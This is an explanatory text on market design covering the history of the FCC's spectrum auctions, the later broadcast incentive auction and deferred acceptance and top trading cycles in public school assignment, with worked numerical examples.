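New Zealand had started selling spectrum in 1990 with Vickrey's second-price rule. One firm bid NZ$100,000 for a licence and paid NZ$6, the second-highest bid. Another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. These figures come from *Auction Design for the Real World*, lecture slides by Preston McAfee, who helped design the American auctions. The licences may well have gone to the right firms, and Vickrey's rule prescribes a low price when there is so little competition. But the government had set no minimum price, and voters could see how much more the winners had been willing to pay.

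Another New Zealand sale probably gave a licence to a company that valued it less than another bidder did. The government offered seven similar television licences at once, each in its own sealed-bid, second-price auction. The Totalisator Agency Board, a betting agency, bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won only one, for NZ$100,000. It did not bid on the seventh, which went to a company that had bid only NZ$255,124. Vickrey's auction is strategy-proof when one item is for sale, but with seven sold separately, a firm that wants two has to guess where to bid and may win none or all seven.

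Similar items can sell at different prices when they are auctioned one after another. In 1981 the electronics company RCA auctioned seven similar satellite transponders in sequence. The first sold for $14.4 million and the sixth for $10.7 million. The buyer who had paid the most sued, and the FCC then annulled the results. Sales can also go wrong when bidders don't have to pay deposits. Because Australia required none when it sold satellite television licences by sealed bid, bidders could submit many bids and then abandon their own high ones. The price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million, and the price of another fell from A$177 million to A$77 million.

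### How the simultaneous auction works

In September 1993 the FCC proposed a mixed design. Companies that wanted the whole country would submit sealed bids for a nationwide set of licences, and the FCC would then auction the same licences region by region. The highest national bid would win if it exceeded the sum of the highest regional bids. Milgrom objected that this favoured national bidders and that prices would depend on the order in which the regions came up. For example, a company hoping to build a national network would have to bid for Chicago before it knew what New York would cost.

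Milgrom and Wilson, hired by the telephone company Pacific Bell, proposed a simultaneous multiple-round auction instead, and McAfee proposed something very similar. Milgrom got the idea from silent auctions at charity events, where guests write rising bids on a sheet beside each item. A guest who finds a ski weekend too expensive can bid on cooking lessons instead. But some guests wait until the last few seconds to bid so that nobody has time to respond, and with billions of dollars at stake, every bidder in a spectrum auction would have reason to do the same.

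In the spectrum auction, the FCC offers all the licences at once and takes bids in rounds. Bidders submit their bids in each round without seeing the others' bids for that round. The FCC then publishes the results, and the highest bid on each licence becomes its standing high bid, which the next bid has to beat by a minimum amount. This lets bidders learn what each licence is likely to cost before they commit themselves, and switch to a cheaper substitute.

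Bidding stays open on all licences until a round passes without a new bid on any of them. This removes the advantage of bidding at the last moment, because any bid gives everyone else another round. In McAfee's version, each licence closed separately after several rounds without a new bid on it, which could force a bidder to give up on its favourite licence too early, for fear that its second choice was about to close.

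With no fixed end, though, everybody might wait to see what the others did. Milgrom's activity rule prevents this. A bidder's deposit determines its eligibility, which is how much it may bid for, measured for example by the number of people the licences would cover. To keep that eligibility, it has to be active, which means holding standing high bids or making new ones. In the FCC's first big sale, the rule tightened over three phases. A bidder eligible for areas with 30 million people had to be active on areas with 10 million in the first phase, 20 million in the second and all 30 million in the third. If it was active on only 10 million in the third phase, it could not bid for more than that for the rest of the auction.

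Bidders could also withdraw a standing high bid, but they had to pay the difference if the licence then sold for less. This dealt with the Australian problem while still letting bidders back out if their plans failed.

Critics said that such an auction would be too complicated to run, so Milgrom had the rules programmed into spreadsheets, with one for each bidder and one for the auctioneer. Pacific Bell also paid for an experiment. Students at the California Institute of Technology bid for licences that the experimenters later bought back at set prices, so the experimenters knew exactly who ought to win. The Stanford University News Service's *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses* gives the results:

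| How often the national bidder won | FCC's first proposal | Simultaneous auction |
|---|---|---|
| When it valued the licences most | 92% | 88% |
| When the regional bidders together valued them more | 53% | 0% |

The FCC adopted the simultaneous design in March 1994.

### The first sales

The first auction took place in July 1994 and lasted five days. *Money Out of Thin Air*, Peter Cramton's study of the sale, reports that the FCC sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. Five licences of the same kind sold for exactly $80 million each, three smaller ones for between $47.0 million and $47.5 million, and the last two for $37 million and $38 million. In New Zealand, the prices of similar licences had differed by a factor of four.

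The sale of 99 regional mobile phone licences began that December, took 112 rounds over more than three months, and raised about $7 billion. By August 2023, the FCC had held 100 auctions of various designs and raised more than $233 billion (FCC, 2023).

Revenue is weak evidence that the licences went to the right firms, because a bad allocation can raise a lot of money too. The similar prices are better evidence, since they suggest that bidders found and used the cheap alternatives. McAfee also points out that in the regional paging auction that followed, four bidders each assembled a nationwide network on a single frequency. But outside a laboratory no one knows what each licence was worth to each bidder, so researchers could not score the sales the way they scored the experiment.

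### The exposure problem

A bidder who needs several licences together can end up with only some of them. Suppose a firm called Unity values licence A at 30 and licence B at 30, but the two together at 100, because its customers want phones that work in both areas. One rival wants only A and values it at 75, and another wants only B and values it at 35. The rivals should get the licences, because their values add up to 110, which is more than Unity's 100.

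Both prices start low and rise together. When they reach 30, Unity has to decide whether to pay more for each licence than the licence is worth on its own. It keeps bidding, because at 35 each it would make a profit of 30 on the pair. At 35 the second rival drops out, which leaves Unity with the standing high bid on B, but the first rival keeps bidding for A. Once the price of A passes 65, Unity can no longer make a profit. It still bids up to 70, because winning A at 68, for example, would mean a total loss of 3, while winning only B would mean a loss of 5. At 70 it gives up. Unity has paid 35 for a licence worth 30 to it, although the second rival valued that licence more.

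Unity could be more cautious and refuse to pay more than 30 for either licence. It would avoid this loss, but if the rivals valued A and B at only 40 each, it would win neither licence when it should win both. This may be why national bidders in the experiment lost 12 per cent of the time when they should have won.

Withdrawing a bid helps only sometimes. If Unity withdraws its bid on B and the second rival returns and bids 35, Unity owes nothing. But if that rival has spent its budget elsewhere and B sells for 20, Unity owes 15, which is worse than keeping the licence.

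An auction could instead let Unity make a package bid for A and B and win both or neither. But package bids create a problem for the small bidders. If Unity bids 90 for the pair, its two rivals must offer more than 90 between them, and each would like the other to pay most of it. If the one who wants B stops at 10, the other must bid more than 80 for A, which is worth only 75 to it. Unity then wins, although the two rivals together value the licences more than Unity does. The FCC's first proposal had this weakness.

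Milgrom later proved that the simultaneous auction comes within one bid increment per licence of an efficient result if bidders treat prices as given and the licences are substitutes for every bidder. Licences are substitutes when a higher price for one never makes a bidder want less of another. A and B are not substitutes for Unity, because it loses interest in B when A becomes expensive. Couples cause trouble in the doctors' match for the same reason.

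How serious the problem is therefore depends partly on how the seller divides up the spectrum. Australian regulators once came to Washington with a plan for "postage stamp" licences, thin slices of spectrum in tiny areas that companies could combine as they liked. Milgrom saw that this would greatly increase the risk that a company would end up with useless fragments. The FCC needed a different design for its 2016–17 purchase of television spectrum, where the items were not substitutes.

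### Why a large bidder may ask for less

Milgrom's other condition fails when a bidder is big enough to affect prices. Suppose a seller has two identical licences and raises a single price until bidders want only two in total. A large company values each licence at 100. A small company wants just one and values it at 60.

| The large company asks for | Price | Its profit | Seller's revenue | Total value created |
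|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two licences | 60 | 2 × (100 − 60) = 80 | 120 | 200 |
| One licence | 0 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 0 | 160 |

If the large company bids for two licences, the price has to rise to 60 before the small company drops out. If it bids for only one, demand equals supply immediately and the price stays at zero. The large company makes more profit with one free licence than with two at 60 each, so it leaves the second to the small company, even though it would have put that licence to better use itself. Economists call this demand reduction. In this example it is profitable whenever the small company's value is above 50, because winning the second licence would then raise the price of the first by more than the large company would gain from the second after paying for it.

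The VCG mechanism would remove the temptation. The large company would pay 60 in total for both licences, which is the loss it causes the small company, and make a profit of 140. But the simultaneous auction is not strategy-proof for bidders buying several similar licences, because it drives those licences towards the same price and so gives the bidders roughly the choice in the table.

Two large companies can also reduce their demand together. If each values either licence at 100 and the pair at 200, they can take one each at the opening price. Neither gains by bidding for both, because the other would keep bidding until the price approached 100. They can do this without a secret agreement, as long as each can signal what it would settle for.

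### Bids as messages

The auction gave bidders several ways to signal to each other. Every licence had a number, and a bidder could end a bid of millions of dollars with those three digits at almost no extra cost. In the 1996–97 auctions, U.S. West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 to outbid McLeod on two Iowa licences in which U.S. West had shown no interest. McLeod stopped bidding in Rochester. The threat cost U.S. West nothing, because McLeod went on to outbid it in Iowa.

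Withdrawals could serve the same purpose. In round 81 of the big sale of 1994–95, WirelessCo outbid American Portable Telecommunications in Houston and Miami, then withdrew both bids later in the day. This looked like an offer to leave American Portable those two cities if it stayed away from others. In the next round American Portable bid on Detroit, where nobody had challenged WirelessCo for nearly forty rounds. Only the bids are public, so the motives are guesses, but both companies stood to gain if they stopped raising each other's prices.

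McAfee found no evidence that such games had helped anybody in the first paging auction, where a large jump in one company's bid may have cost it a million dollars, but the later cases are harder to dismiss. The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a list of amounts, and later by hiding who had made each bid. These changes made threats harder, but hiding identities also removed some of the information that had been a reason for holding an open auction. A bidder who can see that an experienced rival wants a licence learns something about the licence's value as well as whom to threaten.

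### Discounts for small firms

The FCC pursued diverse ownership mainly through bidding credits, which let certain firms pay only part of what they bid. In the regional paging auction, firms owned by women or minorities got a 40 per cent credit on two of the six blocks of licences. McAfee compares two blocks with the same amount of spectrum. The one with the credit sold for $90.9 million after the discount, and the one without it for $92.6 million. The credit helped these firms win licences, but they had evidently bid against each other until the discount was gone.

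After the Supreme Court made racial preferences harder to defend in 1995, the FCC based its discounts on firm size. In 1996 it reserved a set of mobile phone licences for smaller businesses and let them pay in instalments over ten years. They bid about $10 billion. The biggest winner, NextWave, had bid $4.7 billion and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel NextWave's licences just because the company had not paid. The instalments had made a bid more like an option, because a firm could bid high, keep the licences if their value rose and go bankrupt if it fell. The auction therefore favoured firms willing to gamble.

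The credits caused trouble again in the AWS-3 auction, which ended in January 2015 and raised nearly $45 billion. Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, which nominally qualified as very small businesses, won licences for $13.3 billion and claimed a 25 per cent discount worth $3.3 billion. Most of their money came from DISH Network, a satellite television company. The FCC decided that DISH controlled both firms and refused the discount. The firms used their available money to pay full price for most of the licences and surrendered the other 197 (Zeman 2015, *Dish's Designated Entities Give Up 197 Spectrum Licenses*).

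The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, later said that the three companies had "made a mockery" of the programme, according to RCR Wireless News' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms*. A 2015 post on the telecoms policy blog Wetmachine, *So What's This “Designated Entity” Thing*, argues instead that the firms had followed the rules as written, and that the credits were a similar share of revenue to those in earlier auctions. The D.C. Circuit's *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. FCC* (2017) upheld the finding that DISH was in control, but told the FCC to give the firms a chance to change their contracts. The FCC still found them ineligible, and the court upheld that decision too, Next TV reported.

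Both sides may be right about the rules. A discount worth billions gives a large company a strong reason to have a small one bid on its behalf, and the FCC had to judge after the auction who really controlled a bidder. Hurwicz's warning about enforcement applies because the bidding could not show whether a bidder was an independent small business or a large company's partner.

### The same licences in 2026

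The surrendered licences stayed unused for more than ten years. The FCC resold them in June 2026 in Auction 113, which offered 200 licences. A letter from the FCC (2026) to DISH's parent company, EchoStar, confirms that most of the spectrum was available because Northstar and SNR had defaulted. The rest came from other defaults and withdrawn bids in the original auction.

Bidding lasted 72 rounds and raised $3.57 billion. According to the FCC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with EchoStar, the two firms had originally bid $3.44 billion for the licences they gave up. They had paid a 15 per cent penalty of $515.6 million in 2015 and could have owed much more if the licences had resold cheaply, but they owed nothing further. The Treasury therefore lost little on paper, but phone users went without the spectrum for a decade, which the penalty formula did not take into account. The FCC raised the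 additional penalty to 20 per cent for Auction 113.

Small firms played almost no part this time. Verizon won 82 licences for $3.16 billion. Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* shows that Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T together took 194 of the 200 licences and paid more than 99 per cent of the money. Discounts for small and rural firms totalled $541,250, according to the FCC's *Public Reporting System*.

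Auction 113 was the first in four years. Congress had let the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapse on 9 March 2023, for the first time in thirty years, after failing to agree on the terms of an extension. Congress authorised this sale separately, and on 4 July 2025 restored the general authority until September 2034.

The next sale covers 160 megahertz in the upper C-band, and bidding starts on 27 April 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the band's present users told the FCC that moving out would cost them $4.33 billion. In the FCC's proposed design, bidders first say how many interchangeable blocks they want in each area as the price rises, and then compete for specific frequencies. Bidders would find it harder to send messages through their bids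 in the first phase because they could not bid on individual licences. Demand reduction would still be possible because the price of every block in an area depends on how many blocks each company asks for.

### Whose goals did the auctions serve?

Telephone companies paid many of the economists who advised on the first auctions. Pacific Bell hired Milgrom and Wilson, PacTel hired McAfee, and Bell Atlantic hired Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow. Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, two historians of economics, argue that the auctions were more of a success for these companies than for game theory or the public. In their account, theory did not identify a single best design, so economists could recommend rules that suited their clients, and the many goals Congress had set gave way to efficiency and revenue. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues more narrowly that no theorem covered the auction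 as a whole, so its designers had to assemble it from partial theories and experiments.

Milgrom has come to accept much of what Guala says. In *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2017) he wrote that economic analysis "dictated nearly all the rule choices" in the first few auctions, but in his Nobel lecture he said that existing theory offered little help with the details, and that the design succeeded without any deep theory of why it should.

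The charge about clients also has some support. Pacific Bell, a regional company, paid for the experiment that found the FCC's plan too favourable to national bidders. McAfee's similar proposal is not fully independent confirmation, because PacTel and Pacific Bell then had the same parent company. But the flaw was real, whoever paid to find it. In the experiment, the FCC's plan gave the licences to the wrong bidder in more than half of the cases where the regional firms valued them more.

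The designers can also reply that the FCC did not depend on the companies' experts. It had its own team of economists under Evan Kwerel, it hired the auction theorist John McMillan as an adviser, and the companies' experts criticised one another's proposals in public. On the goals, Milgrom answers that the law put efficient use first. The FCC also tried to protect competition in the 1994–95 sale by barring any company from holding both of the licences on offer in an area.

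The critics' point about revenue looks stronger now than it did in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress set the auctions and timelines in the 2025 law to meet budget targets, and that the Congressional Budget Office expects them to raise more than $85 billion by 2034. For the upper C-band sale, the FCC kept discounts of 15 and 25 per cent for small businesses and 15 per cent for rural providers. But it declined to cap in advance how much spectrum one company could buy, and it rejected requests for a separate rural auction and an early application period for Native American tribes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order*, 2026). Congress and the FCC made these choices, and a simultaneous auction could also have worked with a cap or a rural reserve.

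## Buying spectrum back from television stations

By 2010 other users already held most of the frequencies that suited mobile phones. Many belonged to television stations, although few viewers still used an antenna. *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017) reports that only 13 per cent of American television households relied on broadcast signals alone by early 2017. To move frequencies from television to mobile use, the FCC designed an "incentive auction" with two linked halves. It bought licences from television stations in the reverse auction and sold the cleared frequencies to mobile companies in the forward auction. Congress authorised the incentive auction in 2012, and bidding ran from March 2016 to March 2017.

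### Who owned what

Mobile companies need the same frequencies over wide areas, so one station that refuses to sell can spoil a whole band. Hundreds of owners would have had to agree, and each could have held out for most of the gain. Policymakers rejected both compulsory purchase and letting the licences expire.

*Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) illustrates the problem with three stations in a line. North and South both broadcast on channel 4. Central lies between them and would interfere with either on the same channel, so it uses channel 3. Suppose North is worth 20 to its owner, South 30 and Central 60, and two mobile companies would each pay 100 for channel 4 if it were empty everywhere.

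If North and South own channel 4 in their areas, both must agree to sell. VCG would pay North 70, which is the 100 from the sale minus South's 30, and would pay South 80, so the FCC would pay 150 for something it could sell for 100.

Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist, had the idea that solved this problem. Under the 2012 law, a station has a right to reach its viewers on some channel, but not necessarily on its present one. If North and South ask too much, the FCC can instead buy out Central and move both of them to channel 3. This option lowers the VCG payments to 30 for North and 40 for South, which the sale proceeds more than cover. Stations could choose whether to sell but could be required to move, and the government set aside up to $1.75 billion for their moving costs, Fortune (2017) reported. Myerson had shown that initial ownership can determine whether efficient trade is possible, and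 here Congress could choose the ownership rules before trading began.

A station's right to reach its viewers also needed a precise definition. Calculating the total interference from a single nationwide channel plan took days of computer time, so the FCC instead ruled that no single station could disturb reception for more than 0.5 per cent of another station's audience. This rule produced a list of about 2.7 million forbidden combinations, such as station A on channel 20 while station B is on channel 21.

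The FCC also had to decide what stations could sell. A station could go off the air, or accept less money and move to a lower, less desirable band. One that gave up its channel could still arrange to share another station's. With few exceptions, the FCC wanted to clear the same channels across the country, but it let the bidding determine how many.

### The descending clock

The reverse auction worked like this for a station that could only stay on the air or sell:

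1. The FCC offered each station a high opening price. A station that declined stayed on the air and needed a channel.
2. In each round, the FCC lowered a single base price, usually by 5 per cent. A station's own offer was the base price multiplied by its "volume", a number that rose with its audience and with the number of stations it could interfere with.
3. Before lowering a station's offer, the FCC's software checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside every station already staying on the air.
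4. If it could, the station either accepted the lower offer or left the auction for good. A station that left received no payment for its licence and kept broadcasting, possibly on a new channel.
5. If it could not, its price froze. The FCC would buy it at that price unless it later decided to clear fewer channels.

The bidding stopped when every station had either left or frozen.

In the three-station example, suppose North and South each have a volume of 1 and Central, which interferes with both, has a volume of 1.5. When the base price drops just below 40, Central's offer drops below 60 and Central leaves the auction. It then needs channel 3, so neither North nor South can fit there, and their prices freeze at about 40 each. The FCC pays 80 and can sell channel 4 for 100. With equal volumes, Central would have left when the base price reached 60, and the FCC would have owed 120.

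A descending clock can lead the FCC to buy the wrong stations. If Central were worth only 47, it would still leave first, at a base price of about 31. The FCC would then buy North and South, which are worth 50 together, although buying Central instead would have given up only 47. No descending clock can always avoid this when the buyer needs two stations together, as the FCC needs North and South here.

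Volumes were also politically contentious because they lowered offers to stations with small audiences. In later simulations, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues found that the lower offers saved money under one model of station values but slightly raised costs under another, which they had based on the actual bids.

### Fitting the stations into fewer channels

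The check in step 3 is a version of a puzzle called graph colouring, in which linked points in a network must have different colours. Here the points are stations and the colours are channels. There were 2,993 stations in the United States and Canada, and with 29 channels the number of possible assignments has more than 4,000 digits. No known method solves every puzzle of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

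The VCG mechanism would have required much more computation than this check. The FCC would have had to find the most valuable set of stations that could fit, then solve the problem again for each winner to calculate its payment. The designers could not solve even one such problem for the whole country, even with weeks of computing time on powerful computers.

An approximate answer would not have been good enough either, because each VCG payment is the difference between two national totals. Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, point out that with 2,000 stations, an error of 1 per cent in one total would change a station's payment by 20 times the value of an average station. With errors that large, stations could no longer safely bid their true values. They also could not have checked the calculation, because the law kept bids confidential.

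The clock required answers only to yes-or-no questions, about 75,000 of them. If the software ran out of time before answering one, the FCC treated the station as one that did not fit and froze its price. The FCC might then pay too much for that station, but it would never promise a channel that did not exist.

Too many such failures would still have been expensive, so the designers built a solver for this puzzle. More than a hundred simulated auctions gave them over a million practice problems. Other software then searched for the combinations of existing methods that did best on these problems. The resulting program, SATFC, ran eight solvers at once. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that it answered over 96 per cent of test questions within the one-minute limit, compared with roughly 80 per cent for the best ready-made solver. In the later simulations, replacing SATFC with the best ready-made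 solver raised both the FCC's payments and the value of the stations it removed by more than 20 per cent.

The designers could compare the clock with VCG only on a smaller problem, the stations around New York. In five simulations, the clock removed stations worth on average about 5 per cent more than the minimum necessary. It also paid stations 24 per cent less than VCG would have. This suggests the FCC lost little by giving up the exact optimum, at least if stations bid honestly.

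### When honesty is obviously best

The auction needed to attract small broadcasters who knew nothing about graph colouring or auction theory. Honest bidding had to be their best strategy, and they had to be able to see that it was.

The economist Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this into a formal property. Li compares the honest strategy with each alternative at the first moment when their moves differ. Honesty is obviously dominant if, in every such comparison, the worst possible result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best possible result of the alternative. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant honest strategy.

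Suppose a station is worth $40 million to its only owner, who has no other stations.

- **The offer is $50 million.** If the owner leaves now, she gains nothing. If she stays and plans to leave once the offer falls below $40 million, she either sells for at least that much or keeps the station. The worst she can do by staying is also to gain nothing.
- **The offer falls to $39 million.** If she leaves, she loses nothing. If she stays, she either sells at a loss or leaves later. The best she can do by staying is to lose nothing.

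A station owner only needs to know that the FCC's offer to her will never rise and that she can leave the auction whenever the FCC lowers it. She does not have to know how the FCC sets prices, what other stations are doing or whether the software works.

Vickrey's second-price auction lacks this property. Carla, who valued the item at 10, might win nothing with an honest bid, while a bid of 11 might win it for 5. To see that 11 is no better, she has to work out that 10 would also have won at that price, and compare the two bids in every other case.

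This difference affects how people bid. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes an experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which each subject took part in 30 auctions of one kind. Theory predicts the same final price in second-price auctions as in open auctions with a rising price, which are obviously strategy-proof. The price matched that prediction 76 per cent of the time in the open auctions, but at most 20 per cent of the time in the second-price auctions. In his own experiment, Li compared three pairs of mechanisms that should in theory give identical results. Subjects made the best choice more often in the obviously strategy-proof version of each pair.

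Owners with one station each also cannot all gain by bidding dishonestly together, because the first to bid dishonestly cannot benefit. But the actual auction was more complicated for stations willing to change bands. Ausubel and colleagues note that a station hoping to move to a lower band might get a better price by first bidding to go off the air. The risk was that its price might freeze before it switched.

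### Owners with several stations

The argument for honesty also fails for an owner with two stations, because withdrawing one from the auction can raise the price of the other. This mirrors demand reduction, in which a large buyer asks for less to keep prices down. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three stations and room for only one after the auction. One firm, here called Alpha, owns stations worth 100 and 300, and another, Beta, owns one worth 500. All three stations have the same volume, and the opening price is 900.

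| | Alpha bids honestly | Alpha withholds the station worth 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each station sold | 500 | 900 |
| The FCC pays | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Alpha's profit | 600 | 800 |
| Beta's profit | 0 | 400 |
| Value of the stations sold | 400 | 600 |

If Alpha bids honestly, Beta leaves the auction at 500 and takes the only channel, and Alpha sells both its stations. If Alpha withholds one station, that station takes the channel immediately, and the prices offered to the other two freeze at the opening level. The FCC buys two stations in both cases, but when Alpha withholds one, the FCC pays 80 per cent more and takes a more valuable pair off the air.

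To estimate the effect of withholding, Doraszelski and colleagues valued 1,670 stations using data on their revenue and past station sales. They then simulated the auction with honest bidding and with strategic withholding. Withholding raised total payments by 42.4 per cent at the FCC's first target of clearing 126 megahertz, and by 13.5 per cent at its final target of 84. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as the firms that withheld. Withholding about 29 stations across the country was enough to produce the 13.5 per cent increase.

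These percentages do not apply directly to what the FCC paid. Simulated payments totaled $2.8 billion for 84 megahertz, while the FCC actually paid $10.1 billion. Doraszelski and colleagues assumed that every eligible station took part, when fewer than half did, and that owners withheld stations only to raise prices in the same local market. They argue that both assumptions make their estimates too low. Their values for individual stations could also be far off. They valued a Los Angeles station at $3.3 billion, but it left the auction at $205 million.

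There is some evidence that owners withheld stations in the real auction. Three private equity firms bought 48 stations beforehand for at least $380 million, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*. They sold 19 to the FCC, generally at a large profit, and another 26 to other buyers soon afterwards, generally at a loss. One of the firms, OTA Broadcasting, owned 11 stations in Pittsburgh and sold only five of them in the auction. These sales are consistent with withholding, but also with ordinary speculation that partly failed because the FCC ended up needing far fewer stations than it first tried to buy. Doraszelski and colleagues reply that one firm's overall return of 509 per cent would not have been possible without highly strategic bidding.

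They propose barring owners from withholding a low-volume station while offering a high-volume one. In their simulations, this rule removed 71 to 89 per cent of the extra payments, though it might not survive a legal challenge. Ausubel, who helped design the auction, and his co-authors also concede that the design could have done more to limit gaming by owners of several stations.

### How much spectrum to clear

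The FCC began with the largest target that the stations' initial commitments allowed. When the mobile companies' bids did not cover the cost, it lowered the target and resumed both auctions.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' total price | Mobile companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
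| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Starting too high added months to the auction and could also raise the payments to stations. A valuable station might freeze in an early stage, and less valuable ones might then leave the auction and take the space that station would need when more channels became available. In the later simulations by Leyton-Brown and colleagues, starting too high raised average payments by 4 to 50 per cent compared with starting at the right target.

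Ausubel and his co-authors argue that 84 megahertz was exactly the efficient amount. Clearing 108 megahertz would have cost another $30 billion, more than the mobile companies offered for all the spectrum. But that $30 billion measures what stations would have been paid, which can be far more than they were worth. In the simulation of the 126-megahertz target with withholding, the FCC paid $22.5 billion for stations worth $4.2 billion. Clearing more spectrum might therefore have been worthwhile even though the mobile companies would not cover the payments. The rule against a deficit meant giving up some good trades, as one would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

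### Who gained

The mobile companies paid $19.8 billion before discounts for 70 megahertz, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017). The other 14 megahertz went to unlicensed devices. The FCC paid just over $10 billion to 175 stations, and more than $7 billion went to the Treasury after expenses.

Most of the 175 stations that sold spectrum planned to keep broadcasting, which limited the programmes viewers lost. Thirty only moved to a lower band, and 133 others planned to share a channel, Microwave Journal reported. NBC's New York station sold its channel for $214 million and planned to share another, according to Next TV's *FCC Auction's Biggest TV Station Payout*. Another 957 stations had to change channels, and the FCC finished moving them in 2020.

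There is stronger evidence that this auction created value than there is for the spectrum sales of the 1990s, which showed what buyers would pay but not the value of what anyone gave up. In this auction, buyers paid about $19.3 billion after discounts for frequencies that sellers had willingly given up for about $10 billion. Buyers therefore valued the frequencies at least $9 billion more than sellers did, before the costs of moving stations and running the auction. Withholding does not weaken this conclusion, because it raised the payments to stations further above what they lost.

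But these prices leave out the effects on people who did not trade, such as viewers who lost a free station and phone users who gained better coverage. A mobile company may also pay for spectrum partly to keep it from its rivals, in which case its bid overstates the benefit to the public. To limit that risk, the FCC reserved up to three blocks in each area for smaller companies. The reserve made little difference because Verizon did not bid and AT&T had tried to drop out before it took effect.

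## Assigning pupils to public schools

The spectrum auctions allocated licences by price. Places at public schools are free, so a city needs another way to assign them. Traditionally, cities used the family's address. Rich parents could choose a school by moving near it, while other parents had to take the one they were given. Letting families apply across the district gives more of them a choice, but many then want the same few schools.

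Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, treated school assignment as a problem of mechanism design, which they believed nobody had done before. They noted that hospitals in the doctors' match have preferences about whom they hire, while public schools have priorities, which are rules about whom they must admit first. State or local law often requires schools to favour, for example, siblings of current pupils or children who live nearby. They therefore treated schools as things to be shared out, and judged the result only by how well it served the pupils.

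### Why the Boston rule punished honest families

From July 1999, Boston's schools gave first priority to children who lived within walking distance and had a sibling at the school. Other children with a sibling there came next, then other children within walking distance, then everyone else. A lottery decided the order within each group.

The district filled the places in rounds, and every admission was final. In the first round, each school admitted pupils who had ranked it first, in order of priority, until it was full. In the second round, schools with places left did the same with the remaining pupils who had ranked them second, and so on down the lists.

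Suppose there are three schools with one place each:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1's ranking | B | A | C |
| Pupil 2's ranking | A | B | C |
| Pupil 3's ranking | A | B | C |
| School A's priorities | Pupil 1 | Pupil 3 | Pupil 2 |
| School B's priorities | Pupil 2 | Pupil 1 | Pupil 3 |
| School C's priorities | Pupil 2 | Pupil 1 | Pupil 3 |

If everyone is honest, B admits pupil 1 in the first round, and A admits pupil 3, who has priority over pupil 2. Pupil 2 has the highest priority at B, her second choice, but B is already full, so she ends up at C. She could have got B by ranking it first. But then pupil 1 would lose B and, because A has already admitted pupil 3, end up at C despite having the highest priority at A. To avoid this, pupil 1 also has to rank her safe school, A, first instead of her favourite, B.

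Parents in Boston were told to be careful how they used their top choices. Two researchers studying a similar rule in Minneapolis noted that a family might do better not to "waste" its first choice on a very popular school.

The Boston rule is Pareto efficient if families rank schools honestly. In the example, pupils 1 and 3 both get their first choice, so any change would hurt one of them. But the result is efficient only with respect to the rankings families submit, and the rule gave many families a reason to submit false ones.

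### Fairness as no justified envy

When the pupils report their preferences honestly, pupil 2 gets a school she likes less than B, and B admits someone with lower priority than hers. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez call this justified envy. They proposed that an assignment is fair if no pupil loses a place she wants to someone with lower priority for it.

A pupil with justified envy and the school she wants are the same thing mathematically as a blocking pair in the doctors' match, with priorities in place of the hospitals' preferences. Deferred acceptance, in which schools hold applications and nothing is final until the end, therefore removes all justified envy. As in the doctors' match, it is strategy-proof for those who apply and gives each of them the best place possible without justified envy. On the example it works like this:

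1. Pupil 1 applies to B, and pupils 2 and 3 apply to A. School A holds pupil 3 and rejects pupil 2.
2. Pupil 2 applies to B, which holds her and rejects pupil 1.
3. Pupil 1 applies to A, which holds her and rejects pupil 3.
4. Pupil 3 applies to B, which rejects her, and then to C, which holds her.

Pupil 1 gets A, pupil 2 gets B and pupil 3 gets C. Nobody has justified envy, but pupils 1 and 2 each have the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would be better off and pupil 3 would still be at C. The only objection is that pupil 3 also wants A and has priority over pupil 2 there. She gained nothing by applying to A, but her application set off the chain of rejections that kept the other two out of their first choices.

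### Trading priorities

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez also proposed top trading cycles, a procedure that treats priority as a weaker claim to a place. High priority at a school improves a pupil's chance of getting in, and she can trade that chance for a place she likes more.

Each pupil points to her favourite school, and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. Pupil 1 points to B, B points to pupil 2, pupil 2 points to A, and A points back to pupil 1, which closes a loop. Every pupil in a loop gets the school she is pointing to, so pupil 1 gets B and pupil 2 gets A. The procedure then repeats with the remaining pupils and places, so pupil 3 gets C.

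The result is always Pareto efficient, and the procedure is strategy-proof. Each pupil points to the best school still available, so any school she would have preferred filled up in earlier loops. She was not part of those loops and could not have broken them up by submitting a false ranking.

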